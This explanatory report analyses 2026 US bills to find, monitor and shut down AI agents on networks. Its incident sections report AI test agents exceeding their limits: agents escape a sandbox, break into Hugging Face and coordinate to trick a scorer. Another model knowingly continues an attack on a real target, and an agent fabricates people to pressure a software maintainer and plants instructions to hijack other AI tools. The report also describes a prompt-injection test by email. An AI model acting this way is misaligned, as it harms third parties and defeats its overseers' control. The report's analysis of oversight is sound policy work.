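# Legislative proposals to help firms and federal agencies detect and stop dangerous AI agents on their networks

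## What are rogue AI agents, and why did Congress take them up?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan or decide and then acts by itself on other computer systems for a person or an organisation. A rogue agent is one that does something its operator, or the owner of the network it works on, has not permitted. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed several laws to help companies and federal agencies find the AI agents inside their networks, identify who made them and who runs them, monitor what they do and cut them off. The central proposal is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House of Representatives, the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler, put forward in early September.

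The bill would work through two existing agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance but does not enforce them. Organisations must follow them only where a law, a contract or another agency requires it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the cyber defence of federal civilian agencies and can give them binding orders, but it mostly offers private companies advice and help. NIST would write standards for securing agents, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, and would work with CISA so that civilian agencies apply them.

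### How an agent acts on a network

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines agents as models "connected to tools and designed to act across many steps". The tools are ordinary programs such as a web browser, a mail client or a database. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program runs the tools for it. That program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, the program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent continues until the task is finished or someone stops it.

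An AI agent gets access to systems beyond its own machine the same way other software does. Someone gives it an account or lets it use theirs, or it holds an access token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password and that usually grants access to some things but not others. The agent sends the token with its requests to a service's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs interact with the service. A calendar service, for example, checks the token and what it allows, but usually cannot tell whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent wrote the request.

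A press release from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), lists three ways agents get onto a network. An employee may start one. For example, a sales manager might connect an assistant to the company mailbox under her own login, after which the company's records show only her. An agent may also come inside bought software, as when a supplier adds one to a customer-service program in a routine update and it takes over the program's existing permissions. Or a vendor may run the agent on its own computers and send only the agent's requests into the customer's network, so there is nothing to find on the customer's machines. The release also claims that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents they have. Gottheimer's office offered no figures for this, but the three routes make it plausible.

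### Four cases that share a name

The same release calls the agents rogue, dangerous and unauthorised within a few sentences, as if the words meant the same thing. Experts can use "rogue" loosely too. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that agents may go rogue when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their instructions. Taken literally, that covers nearly everything an agent does, since people use agents to avoid spelling out each step. Separating four cases is more useful, because they call for different remedies.

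The sales manager's assistant may do exactly what she asked and harm nobody, so there may be no misbehaviour to detect. It is still unauthorised because the company never approved it, and the company cannot limit the access of an assistant it does not know about.

An approved agent can exceed its limits. Tuquero describes a man who told his AI assistant in August to book him a gym class. The agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the rules were supposed to allow, removed another person from a waitlist and moved the man up a place. Checking a list of approved agents would not have revealed the problem, because the man had chosen and switched on the agent himself.

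An outsider can also hijack an approved agent, typically through prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent will read so that it follows the outsider's instructions. The Hacker News reported that the security firm Varonis built a test agent with a mailbox of invented business data, then got it to forward mock access keys and a fake customer list to an outside address by sending it one plain email. A software patch does not remove this weakness, and the proposed remedy was to restrict what the agent can do on its own.

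Lastly, an agent that nobody at an organisation started, bought or approved can break in from outside. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google investigators traced one such campaign to a suspected criminal who first got into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. These agents did what their operator wanted, so they were rogue only from the victims' point of view.

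To the company that runs it, an agent can therefore be an approved one exceeding its limits, while to the company it attacks, the same agent is an intruder. The incident that did most to bring the subject before Congress was a case of both.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Two models took part in what followed: GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

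OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes the sequence of events. On 8 July agents reached the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service OpenAI provided for fetching software packages. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July the agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get inside. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, gained full control of at least one production server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker, they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

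Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs. The company's forensic timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, dates the first action to the early hours of 9 July and the last to the afternoon of 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half days of that period inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to a further passage that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

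OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text, but they state that, apart from what they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

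Hugging Face concluded from its own logs that the agents attacked it to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, found that most of the effort went into learning how the automated scorer worked, so as to trick it into passing tasks that were impossible by the intended route. Their evidence is better than the logs, and OpenAI's figures fit it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The attack could not have raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

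Hugging Face detected the agents through a combination of signals, using a system in which language models sort security alerts. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 16 July 2026) reports that the intruder moved through the company's internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. At that point it did not know which model was behind the attack.

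OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July its staff asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert inside OpenAI's own network led them to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its clean-up. Nobody knew whose agents these were until a week after their last recorded action.

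OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the package service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

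### Other incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted other developers to check their records. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had mistakenly left internet access open, although the model's instructions stated that it had no access and was in a simulation. In the worst case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The same agents were approved ones exceeding their limits at Anthropic and outside intruders at the three organisations. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

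It is harder to say how far the model was simply mistaken. Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up. But in one of the three, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real and continued the attack. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models themselves for explaining away evidence and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

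Meta and Google reported similar break-ins during tests by the same firm. Meta's involved one outside system, according to CultureAI's *The rise of rogue AI agents*. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini got into three companies' servers in May, though reportedly without retrieving any information. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins only in mid-September, after Gottheimer and Lawler had announced their bill.

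The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a different kind of incident. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, so none escaped, but in 10 of 122 test runs they took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious, according to AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI had approved this agent, which then exceeded its limits, but to the project it was an outsider trying to get in. The agent also left instructions where other people's AI coding tools might pick them up, which would have hijacked those tools had it worked. AISI's security team stopped the tests within an hour of noticing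 unusual traffic on 28 July, but by then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days.

### From the incidents to the bills

Gottheimer had already proposed an earlier text of his plan in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In July the attack gave him an example well known in Washington, which his office's press release cites. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran moved faster, introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the act names the incident. In the Senate, a homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, used it to call for new regulation and to announce a bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators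 debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

The Hugging Face incident is a less apt example for the Stop Rogue AI Act than its sponsors imply. Their press release is mostly about agents that employees, software suppliers and vendors bring onto a network. OpenAI's agents did not reach Hugging Face in any of those ways, and a perfect list of Hugging Face's own agents would not have included them. OpenAI knew it was running the agents, but it did not watch them closely enough and had no one ready to stop them when the first alerts came in. The incident is therefore a good argument for monitoring agents and being able to cut them off, but a weaker one for the inventory that the sponsors put first. It also supports Gottheimer's complaint that nobody can tell who is behind an agent, although intruders using stolen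 credentials are the agents least likely to identify themselves.

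## What would the Stop Rogue AI Act require?

Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, NIST would write standards that federal agencies and the companies that sell to them would have to follow. The standards would be voluntary for everyone else. The sponsors' press release and Sabin's report for Axios summarize the bill but quote only a few words of it. Gottheimer's June amendment to the defence bill has more detail on contracts and deadlines and is a useful guide to what the summaries leave out, although the sponsors may have changed those details since.

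### The standards NIST would write

Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software with an agent that reads referral letters and books appointments. According to Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, the standards would describe how the hospital could find and list the agent, verify who built and operates it, monitor it in real time, and allow, deny or revoke its access.

The bill calls for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents", in the words Sabin quotes. Other programs can use a machine-readable list, so the hospital's login system could turn away any agent not on it. A yearly survey would not be continuous and would miss agents that start and finish within minutes. It is less clear whose agents belong on the list. The sponsors' release refers to agents "operating on" an organisation's systems. The hospital could argue that it has nothing to list if the supplier runs the booking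 agent on its own computers. Wei Chen, the chief legal officer of Infoblox, a company that supports the bill, describes it as covering agents "interacting with" an agency's systems. That reading would include the supplier's agent, and it is more useful because the agent can read the same patient letters wherever it runs.

Verifying an agent means establishing its identity and its provenance, which is verifiable information about who created or operates it. According to the release, a vendor's own claims about these should not be enough. "Who built it" could be ambiguous, because one company may have trained the model behind the hospital's agent while another built the scheduling software around it. The hospital needs to know both companies, because it would ask the software supplier to change what the agent is allowed to do, but only the model's developer may be able to fix a fault that appears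 after a model update.

Monitoring would cover prompt injection, data theft and agents that exceed their approved limits. The hospital would have to write those limits down first. If it never specified that the agent may read referral letters and calendars but not billing records, a monitor could not tell that opening a bill is a violation. Monitoring the agent's actions can reveal data theft, but to detect prompt injection the hospital would also need to check incoming letters for planted instructions.

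The power to allow, deny or revoke would apply at any time to an agent's access, actions and interactions. Because actions would be controlled separately from access, the hospital could let the agent book appointments but not cancel them. According to the release, this gives people "the final say". In *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, Gottheimer also promises that organisations could cut off an agent "the second something looks wrong". No person reacts that quickly, so to keep both promises, a program would have to suspend the agent automatically and leave a person to decide whether to restore it. The hospital would want to know what happens to the day's appointments while the agent is suspended.

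Sabin lists two subjects for the standards beyond the four in the press release. One is how to evaluate an agent's security and reliability, which a buyer would presumably want done before using it. The other is how to produce "tamper-proof" logs of what agents do. An intruder with enough control over a machine can usually alter or delete the files on it, so a more realistic aim is a tamper-evident log, in which any later change can be detected. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had that kind of control over several clusters of machines.

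NIST would publish "standards, guidelines and best practices". An agency can check a contractor against a precise requirement, such as a maximum time between an order to revoke an agent's credentials and the moment they stop working. If NIST produced mostly general advice, such as "monitor agents appropriately", the binding part of the bill would have little effect because agencies would have few specific requirements to enforce.

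### Who would have to follow them

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and neither summary mentions fines. IANS reports that the sponsors are concerned about hidden agents in hospitals and utilities as well as government agencies. But most hospitals and utilities are private or local bodies, which could ignore the standards unless they sell to the federal government.

Gottheimer's comparison to reporters, that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", has the same weakness. Drivers must have a licence, and a public authority issues it after testing them. The bill, as its sponsors summarise it, has each organisation keep its own list of agents, with no central register or licensing body. A number plate helps a stranger after a crash because the police can look it up in one place. Another company's private inventory would not help a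 company attacked by an unknown agent in this way, unless the agent carried an identity that outsiders could check.

The act would apply the standards to federal agencies in two ways. First, NIST and CISA would add the standards to the cybersecurity guidance that agencies already use, so agencies would not have to run a separate programme for AI agents. CISA's part covers only civilian agencies. Second, agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy AI agents. This requirement could also cover the military if the purchasing rules apply across the government.

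The two accounts differ on whether contractors must adopt the safeguards. Gottheimer's office says the bill "requires" them to, while Sabin writes that it "would push for" those bidding for new deals to meet the standards. A requirement would exclude a company that fell short, while a push might only give a better-prepared competitor an advantage when an agency compares bids. The sponsors know their bill but have reason to make it sound firm, so only the bill's operative clause can settle which account is right.

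The press release also leaves unclear which of a contractor's agents the standards would cover. It includes no limit, but press releases rarely contain that kind of detail. An engineering company might sell equipment to the Army and also run several hundred agents in its marketing and payroll departments. If the duty applies to the whole company, a single federal contract would bring all of those agents under the standards, but they would be exempt if it applies only to agents used for government work. Under the narrower reading, the standards would not have applied to the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, even if the developer sold agents to federal agencies, because those tests were its own research.

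### How the June amendment differed

| Point | June amendment | Stop Rogue AI Act, as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Secretary of Defense | NIST, working with CISA |
| Time to write the standards | 180 days | One year |
| Proof of identity | Self-attested identity not enough on its own | Verifiable identity and provenance, beyond a vendor's word |
| Prompt injection | No mention | Among the things to detect |
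| Contracts | Sets out required terms | Safeguards in how contractors and agencies buy and deploy agents |
| Existing contracts | Exempt | Sabin mentions only new deals |

The Secretary of Defense was a natural choice for an amendment to a defence bill. The Defense Department buys more than any other federal agency, so its contract terms reach many suppliers. NIST lacks that buying power, but companies with no military business already use its guidance, and they are more likely to adopt a civilian standard than one written for the Pentagon. Since the September bill leaves most organisations free to choose whether to adopt the standard, NIST's wider appeal probably outweighs the lost buying power.

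The substance of the rule on identity remained. A self-attested identity is one that the agent or its vendor declares, as when a program identifies itself as a certain company's booking assistant. Any program can make the same claim, so without an independent check, an attacker could easily add a false entry to an inventory.

Only the September version includes detecting prompt injection, which fills a gap in the June amendment. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a referral letter, and a hospital's agent obeys it by sending patient records to an outside address. The agent would still pass all of the amendment's identity checks because it is on the inventory, its maker and operator are known, and its credentials are valid.

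The exemption for existing contracts is the provision most at odds with the sponsors' complaint that agents arrive inside software an organisation already has. If an agency signed a five-year software contract shortly before the new terms took effect, and the supplier added an agent in an update two years later, the June text would exempt the contract. The agency would have to negotiate for an inventory entry or proof of identity that a new customer would get automatically. Such exemptions spare the government from reopening thousands of agreements at once, which would be slow and expensive. A narrower one could exempt old contracts but apply the terms to any agent added after a certain date.

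### Which programs would count as AI agents

What the bill would require depends on how it defines an AI agent, and neither summary gives the definition. IANS's report on the proposal describes agents as software that carries out tasks, makes decisions and works with other systems "with limited human involvement". This is a journalist's description, not legal text, but it contains the elements that a legal definition would have to address. The exact wording could determine whether the bill covers three common kinds of software.

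It is unclear whether an email assistant operates with limited human involvement if it reads a mailbox, decides which messages need an answer and drafts the replies, but waits for a person to press "send". The person controls the only step that affects anyone else. Yet the assistant has already read the whole mailbox, and a planted instruction could lead it to put confidential details into a draft that a busy employee approves without reading closely. Excluding such products from the definition would let suppliers avoid the standards by adding an approval button, while including them would bring a good deal of ordinary office software into the inventory.

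Any sensible definition of an AI agent would include a coding agent, which edits files, runs commands and installs packages, often for hours, but coding agents are hard to count. Three hundred programmers at one company may use the same product, and each may run several copies in parallel. An inventory with one entry for the product would be easy to maintain but would not help anyone identify which copy deleted a database. One with an entry for every copy would change from minute to minute and could run to thousands of lines. The phrase "all AI agents" does not specify which kind of inventory NIST should ask for.

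The hardest case to classify is a scripted bot that calls an AI model. Each night, a company's program collects the day's invoices, asks a model which department should pay each one, and files it according to the answer. Programmers fixed every step in advance, and the model only picks from a list. But the model makes a decision, and the program acts on other systems as a result, with nobody watching. Under IANS's wording, the bot is an agent, though a definition that required the model to choose its own next step would exclude it.

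How much harm a program can do depends more on what it has access to than on how freely its model can plan. A bot that can only choose which department receives an invoice can do no worse than send it to the wrong one. If "pay now" is added to its list of answers, the same simple design can send money to a fraudster who words an invoice cleverly.

A broad definition of "agent" would fill inventories with nearly every program that calls a model, and security staff would struggle to pick out the few that can do serious damage. A narrow definition would miss some of those. If the statute gives it enough discretion, NIST could reduce the problem by asking organisations to list every agent but closely monitor only those that can spend money, delete data or send it outside the organisation.

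### How long it would take

NIST would have one year from enactment to produce the standards. If the bill keeps the later intervals in the June amendment, officials would then have 120 days to propose purchasing rules and another 180 days to issue guidance to agencies, for a total of 665 days, or about 22 months. The June amendment allowed only 180 days for the standards and 480 days in total.

If the bill became law on 3 January 2027, the standards would be due on 3 January 2028, the proposed purchasing rules on 2 May 2028 and the agency guidance on 29 October 2028. Even then, few contractors would have new obligations. Such obligations are usually imposed through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs what US agencies buy and what their contracts must contain. A proposed change to it is not binding until officials have taken public comments and issued a final rule, which would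 apply to new contracts as agencies sign them. Most contractors would probably not see the new terms in their contracts before 2029.

The extra time for NIST is easy to defend. Six months is very little time to write standards for discovery, identity, monitoring, revocation and logging, and rushed standards could lock weak methods into federal contracts for years. Even a year may be tight, and neither summary mentions additional money for the work. Waiting has a drawback, because the products change faster than NIST can publish. NIST could reduce this problem by specifying results, such as how quickly an organisation must be able to cut off an agent, and leaving the choice of technology open.

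### Who supports the bill, and their case

The sponsors' release names five supporters. Palo Alto Networks sells network security products. Infoblox sells software for managing and protecting a company's part of the domain name system, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. GoDaddy registers domain names and hosts websites. The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI are advocacy groups.

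The bill would create demand for things the three companies sell or could easily sell. Daniel Kroese, who runs public policy at Palo Alto Networks, praises it for promoting continuous visibility, monitoring, identity verification and control, which are much of what a security firm sells. Chen of Infoblox welcomes open standards "built on existing internet infrastructure like the domain name system" and contrasts them with proprietary platforms that would tie agencies to one supplier. Neither the release's list of provisions nor Sabin's report mentions the domain name system. If the bill does favour it, Congress would be steering NIST towards a technology that two of the five supporters depend on for their income.

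The domain name system may still be a reasonable choice. It is open and nearly every organisation already uses it, so a standard built on it could spread cheaply. Jared Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, similarly argues that open standards would keep the market accessible to businesses of every size. But the companies' interest is a good reason for NIST to compare the alternatives itself.

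No hospital, utility or developer of large AI models is on the list of supporters. Developers would have to supply much of the evidence about who built an agent, and hospitals and utilities that adopted the standards would have to pay for inventories and monitoring. Their views would be better evidence of whether the plan is workable than praise from companies that expect to sell the tools.

Lawler presents the bill as an alternative to slowing AI down. "A pause is not a safeguard," he told reporters, citing states that have put a moratorium on AI infrastructure. He argued that such a moratorium does not produce a kill switch or a list of the agents already on a hospital network. He added that if the United States slows down while others speed up, the result will be "someone else's AI" rather than safer AI.

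Lawler is right that halting construction does nothing about agents already at work, and organisations would need to find and control those agents whatever Congress decided about future models. But someone who favours a pause could also support every provision of the bill. They could argue that its standards might not arrive until a year after enactment, with the contract terms later still, and that a pause would give time to write them. Lawler's objection that a pause would affect foreign competition does not address this argument about timing. His bill would ask NIST to describe how organisations can withdraw an agent's access to their own systems. This is not a kill switch, because it stops the agent on those systems but may leave it running elsewhere.

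Sabin's doubts are mostly about whether the bill will pass. Other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress, and in the week she reported on the plan, US officials were urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. A bill that is voluntary for most companies fits that policy better than one with fines or licences. The purchasing requirement could meet resistance, since the government would use contracts to impose the kind of rules it tells other countries not to put into law.

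### Where the plan stands

Gottheimer first tried to attach his proposal to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year, which gives the proposal a much better chance than if it had to get through both chambers alone. Attaching it is difficult for Gottheimer because he is in the minority party. The House usually debates a bill of this size under a structured rule. As the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* explains, this means members can offer only the amendments that the Rules Committee has listed in a report, and the committee coordinates its choices with the majority party's leaders.

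The House bill does not include Gottheimer's amendment on AI agents. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, the floor list for the defence bill, shows five amendments under his name, on arrest warrants from the International Criminal Court, smuggling on the Gaza-Egypt border, antisemitism in the military academies, science education, and job training for people leaving the forces. The House adopted all five by voice vote, in large batches with other members' proposals. *Gottheimer Champions Six Amendments and Other Key Priorities* (2026), his own account of what he won, also lists money for defence against drones and a ban on Chinese monitoring equipment in military rail cars, but nothing about AI agents. The Rules Committee most likely left the agent amendment off its list.

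The House adopted several AI amendments in similar batches, so the subject itself was not the obstacle. One requires a report on AI-powered attacks and scams against military installations, and another an assessment of whether current security frameworks protect AI data centres from foreign spies. A third directs the Defense Secretary to issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on espionage and insider threats. These provisions call for studies or advice, whereas Gottheimer's plan would have added new terms to contracts. The House also accepted some binding purchasing bans, but these covered equipment and services linked to China and other foreign adversaries, and such bans have long been easier to agree on.

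The attack on Hugging Face also probably came too late to influence which amendments House members could offer to the defence bill. The House voted down the first rule for debating the bill on 30 June, by 198 votes to 224, according to LegiList (2026), a site that tracks legislation. That was more than a week before the agents' first recorded action against Hugging Face. House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the bill's passage on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack. Gottheimer voted against the bill over unrelated provisions on voter eligibility and LGBTQ people. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final text, which left one more chance to add provisions on agents.

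According to the sponsors' release, Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the separate bill on September 9. Sabin had reported that they would introduce it on September 3. Palo Alto Networks' statement in the release calls it the AI Agent Standardization and Security Act, presumably the title of an earlier draft. The release lists no other cosponsors and mentions no committee or Senate version.

Lawler's support gives the bill a sponsor from the House majority, which helps because the majority's leaders control which bills reach the floor. But several House committees could each claim part of the bill and delay it. The Science Committee handles NIST, the Homeland Security Committee handles CISA, and the Oversight Committee handles federal purchasing in general. The bill has not become law, and very little time is left. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all its unfinished bills lapse.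 A member of the new Congress would then have to reintroduce the plan, and it would start over in both chambers.

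## What do the other bills propose?

The Stop Rogue AI Act would leave the job of finding an agent and cutting it off mainly to the network's owner. Other bills in the same Congress would give part of that job to companies that develop AI models, large online platforms, or CISA on behalf of hospitals, power stations and water utilities.

Suppose a hospital's staff notice that an AI agent nobody recognises is copying patient records to an outside address. They can disconnect the machines it is using without any new law, but they also need to find out whose agent it is, keep it from coming back and get help. The bills differ in which of these needs they would address.

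### A shutdown duty for developers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would apply only to the largest developers, meaning companies that run an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. CISA would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

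Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend an account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. Suspending one account would help the hospital most, because doing so could stop the intruder without disrupting the developer's other customers.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The bill asks CISA to consider milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. CISA would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt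 critical infrastructure.

None of this works on downloaded copies of a model, such as one on a criminal's server, because the developer can stop only its own copies. CISA would have to take account of how developers release their models, but no definition can give developers control over copies on other people's machines.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a company to act. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might require only a slowdown or the suspension of one account.

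A model's conduct counts as an incident, even if it causes no damage, when the model resists a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Other unintended conduct counts only if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

If the agent in the hospital's network belongs to a supplier and has disobeyed its instructions, Homeland Security could probably act at once, because the bill counts disobedience in critical infrastructure as a loss of control. If a criminal set the agent to steal records, it is doing what its operator intended. The developer would be able to suspend the criminal's account, but Homeland Security could not order it to do so unless the agent had also, for example, hidden its actions from a monitor.

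More seriously, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The attack on Hugging Face and the other developers' break-ins all began in tests. The sponsors could answer that an agent loose on the internet is no longer being tested, and the bill's definition of red-teaming does require a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a developer's lawyers could argue that the term covers a test with a faulty sandbox.

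The act might therefore not cover the attack its sponsors use to promote it. This may be because the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The text does not mention the attack, although DeepLearning.AI reported that it did. It lets CISA redefine only which companies and technology the act covers, although Roll Call describes the agency as deciding which incidents are covered. Congress itself would have to narrow the exclusion for testing.

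A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its activity records, warn affected users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fines would equal a year's revenue after 25 days. Other violations, such as failing to maintain the shutdown abilities, could cost up to $2 million a day.

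Developers would also have to report a covered incident to Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it, which is slow for a victim. Even if the bill had covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI traced to its own agents on 20 July, a report would not have been due until 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI went public. The bill does not require the developer to tell the victim, and it exempts the non-public information in these reports from public-records laws.

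The hospital would get no new power. Its staff could alert CISA or the developer, but to find the right developer they would need to know which model the agent used, and Hugging Face could not work that out from its logs. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. That is a good reason to pass the act, because finding an agent's developer is of little use if the developer cannot stop the agent. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Representative Ted Lieu's office, 2026), Lieu called in August for Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

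### Registered agents on large platforms

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wrote the AI AGENT Act mainly to promote competition. Platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to let users choose an outside agent to shop, post or manage an account for them. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) connects the bill to a similar scheme Warner first proposed in 2019. The bill matters for security because platforms would have to admit agents they might now turn away, and those agents would have to identify themselves in return.

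Warner released a draft in June and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require anyone who offers such an agent, or runs one only for themselves, to first register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate them.

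The draft does not clearly bar an agent from the platforms while its provider waits, so a dishonest provider might operate for nearly six months with only its own word as proof. Gottheimer's June amendment treated that kind of proof as insufficient. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office presents registration as a defence against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, like the quiz app associated with Cambridge Analytica. But someone willing to deceive users would probably also lie on a registration form.

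Agents would have to record their actions in real time and give the records to the user, or delete them, at the user's request. Deletion protects privacy, but it would also let a fraudster who runs his own agent erase the evidence, and the draft gives the platform no right to see the records. Users would get an easy way to withdraw an agent's permission, and the platform would have to be notified promptly. NIST would identify or write technical standards for these withdrawals and for records that others can audit.

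A platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if the customer had withdrawn consent or if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or other malicious activity. It could also block an agent the first time the agent failed to meet the platform's security standards, which the platform would have to file with the FTC. The platform would then have to give the provider an explanation and 14 days to fix the problem, but it could keep the agent out during that time. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if it found the refusal arbitrary or unsupported.

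The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so one flaw that exposed 10,000 accounts would count as 10,000 violations. This would give providers of popular agents a strong reason to take care, but it would do little to deter criminals the FTC cannot find.

Under the bill, agents are supposed to enter through their own interface, where a platform can recognise and restrict them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that take control of a user's browser and appear to be the user. Criminals have every reason to use the browser, because it would let their agents avoid those restrictions.

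The firm also asks whether mandatory access would give attackers more ways in. It notes that the bill does not settle who pays when an approved agent exceeds its instructions, for example by booking a much more expensive hotel than the user expected. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* judged that the necessary privacy and security protections were not yet in place, which may be why Warner began with a draft.

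The bill would not help the hospital, which is far too small to be a covered platform. A large platform would learn whom to contact about a registered agent, but it would have less freedom to exclude agents. Platforms can currently exclude them through their terms of service, but under the bill they would need a permitted reason and might have to defend it before the FTC.

### Help for infrastructure operators

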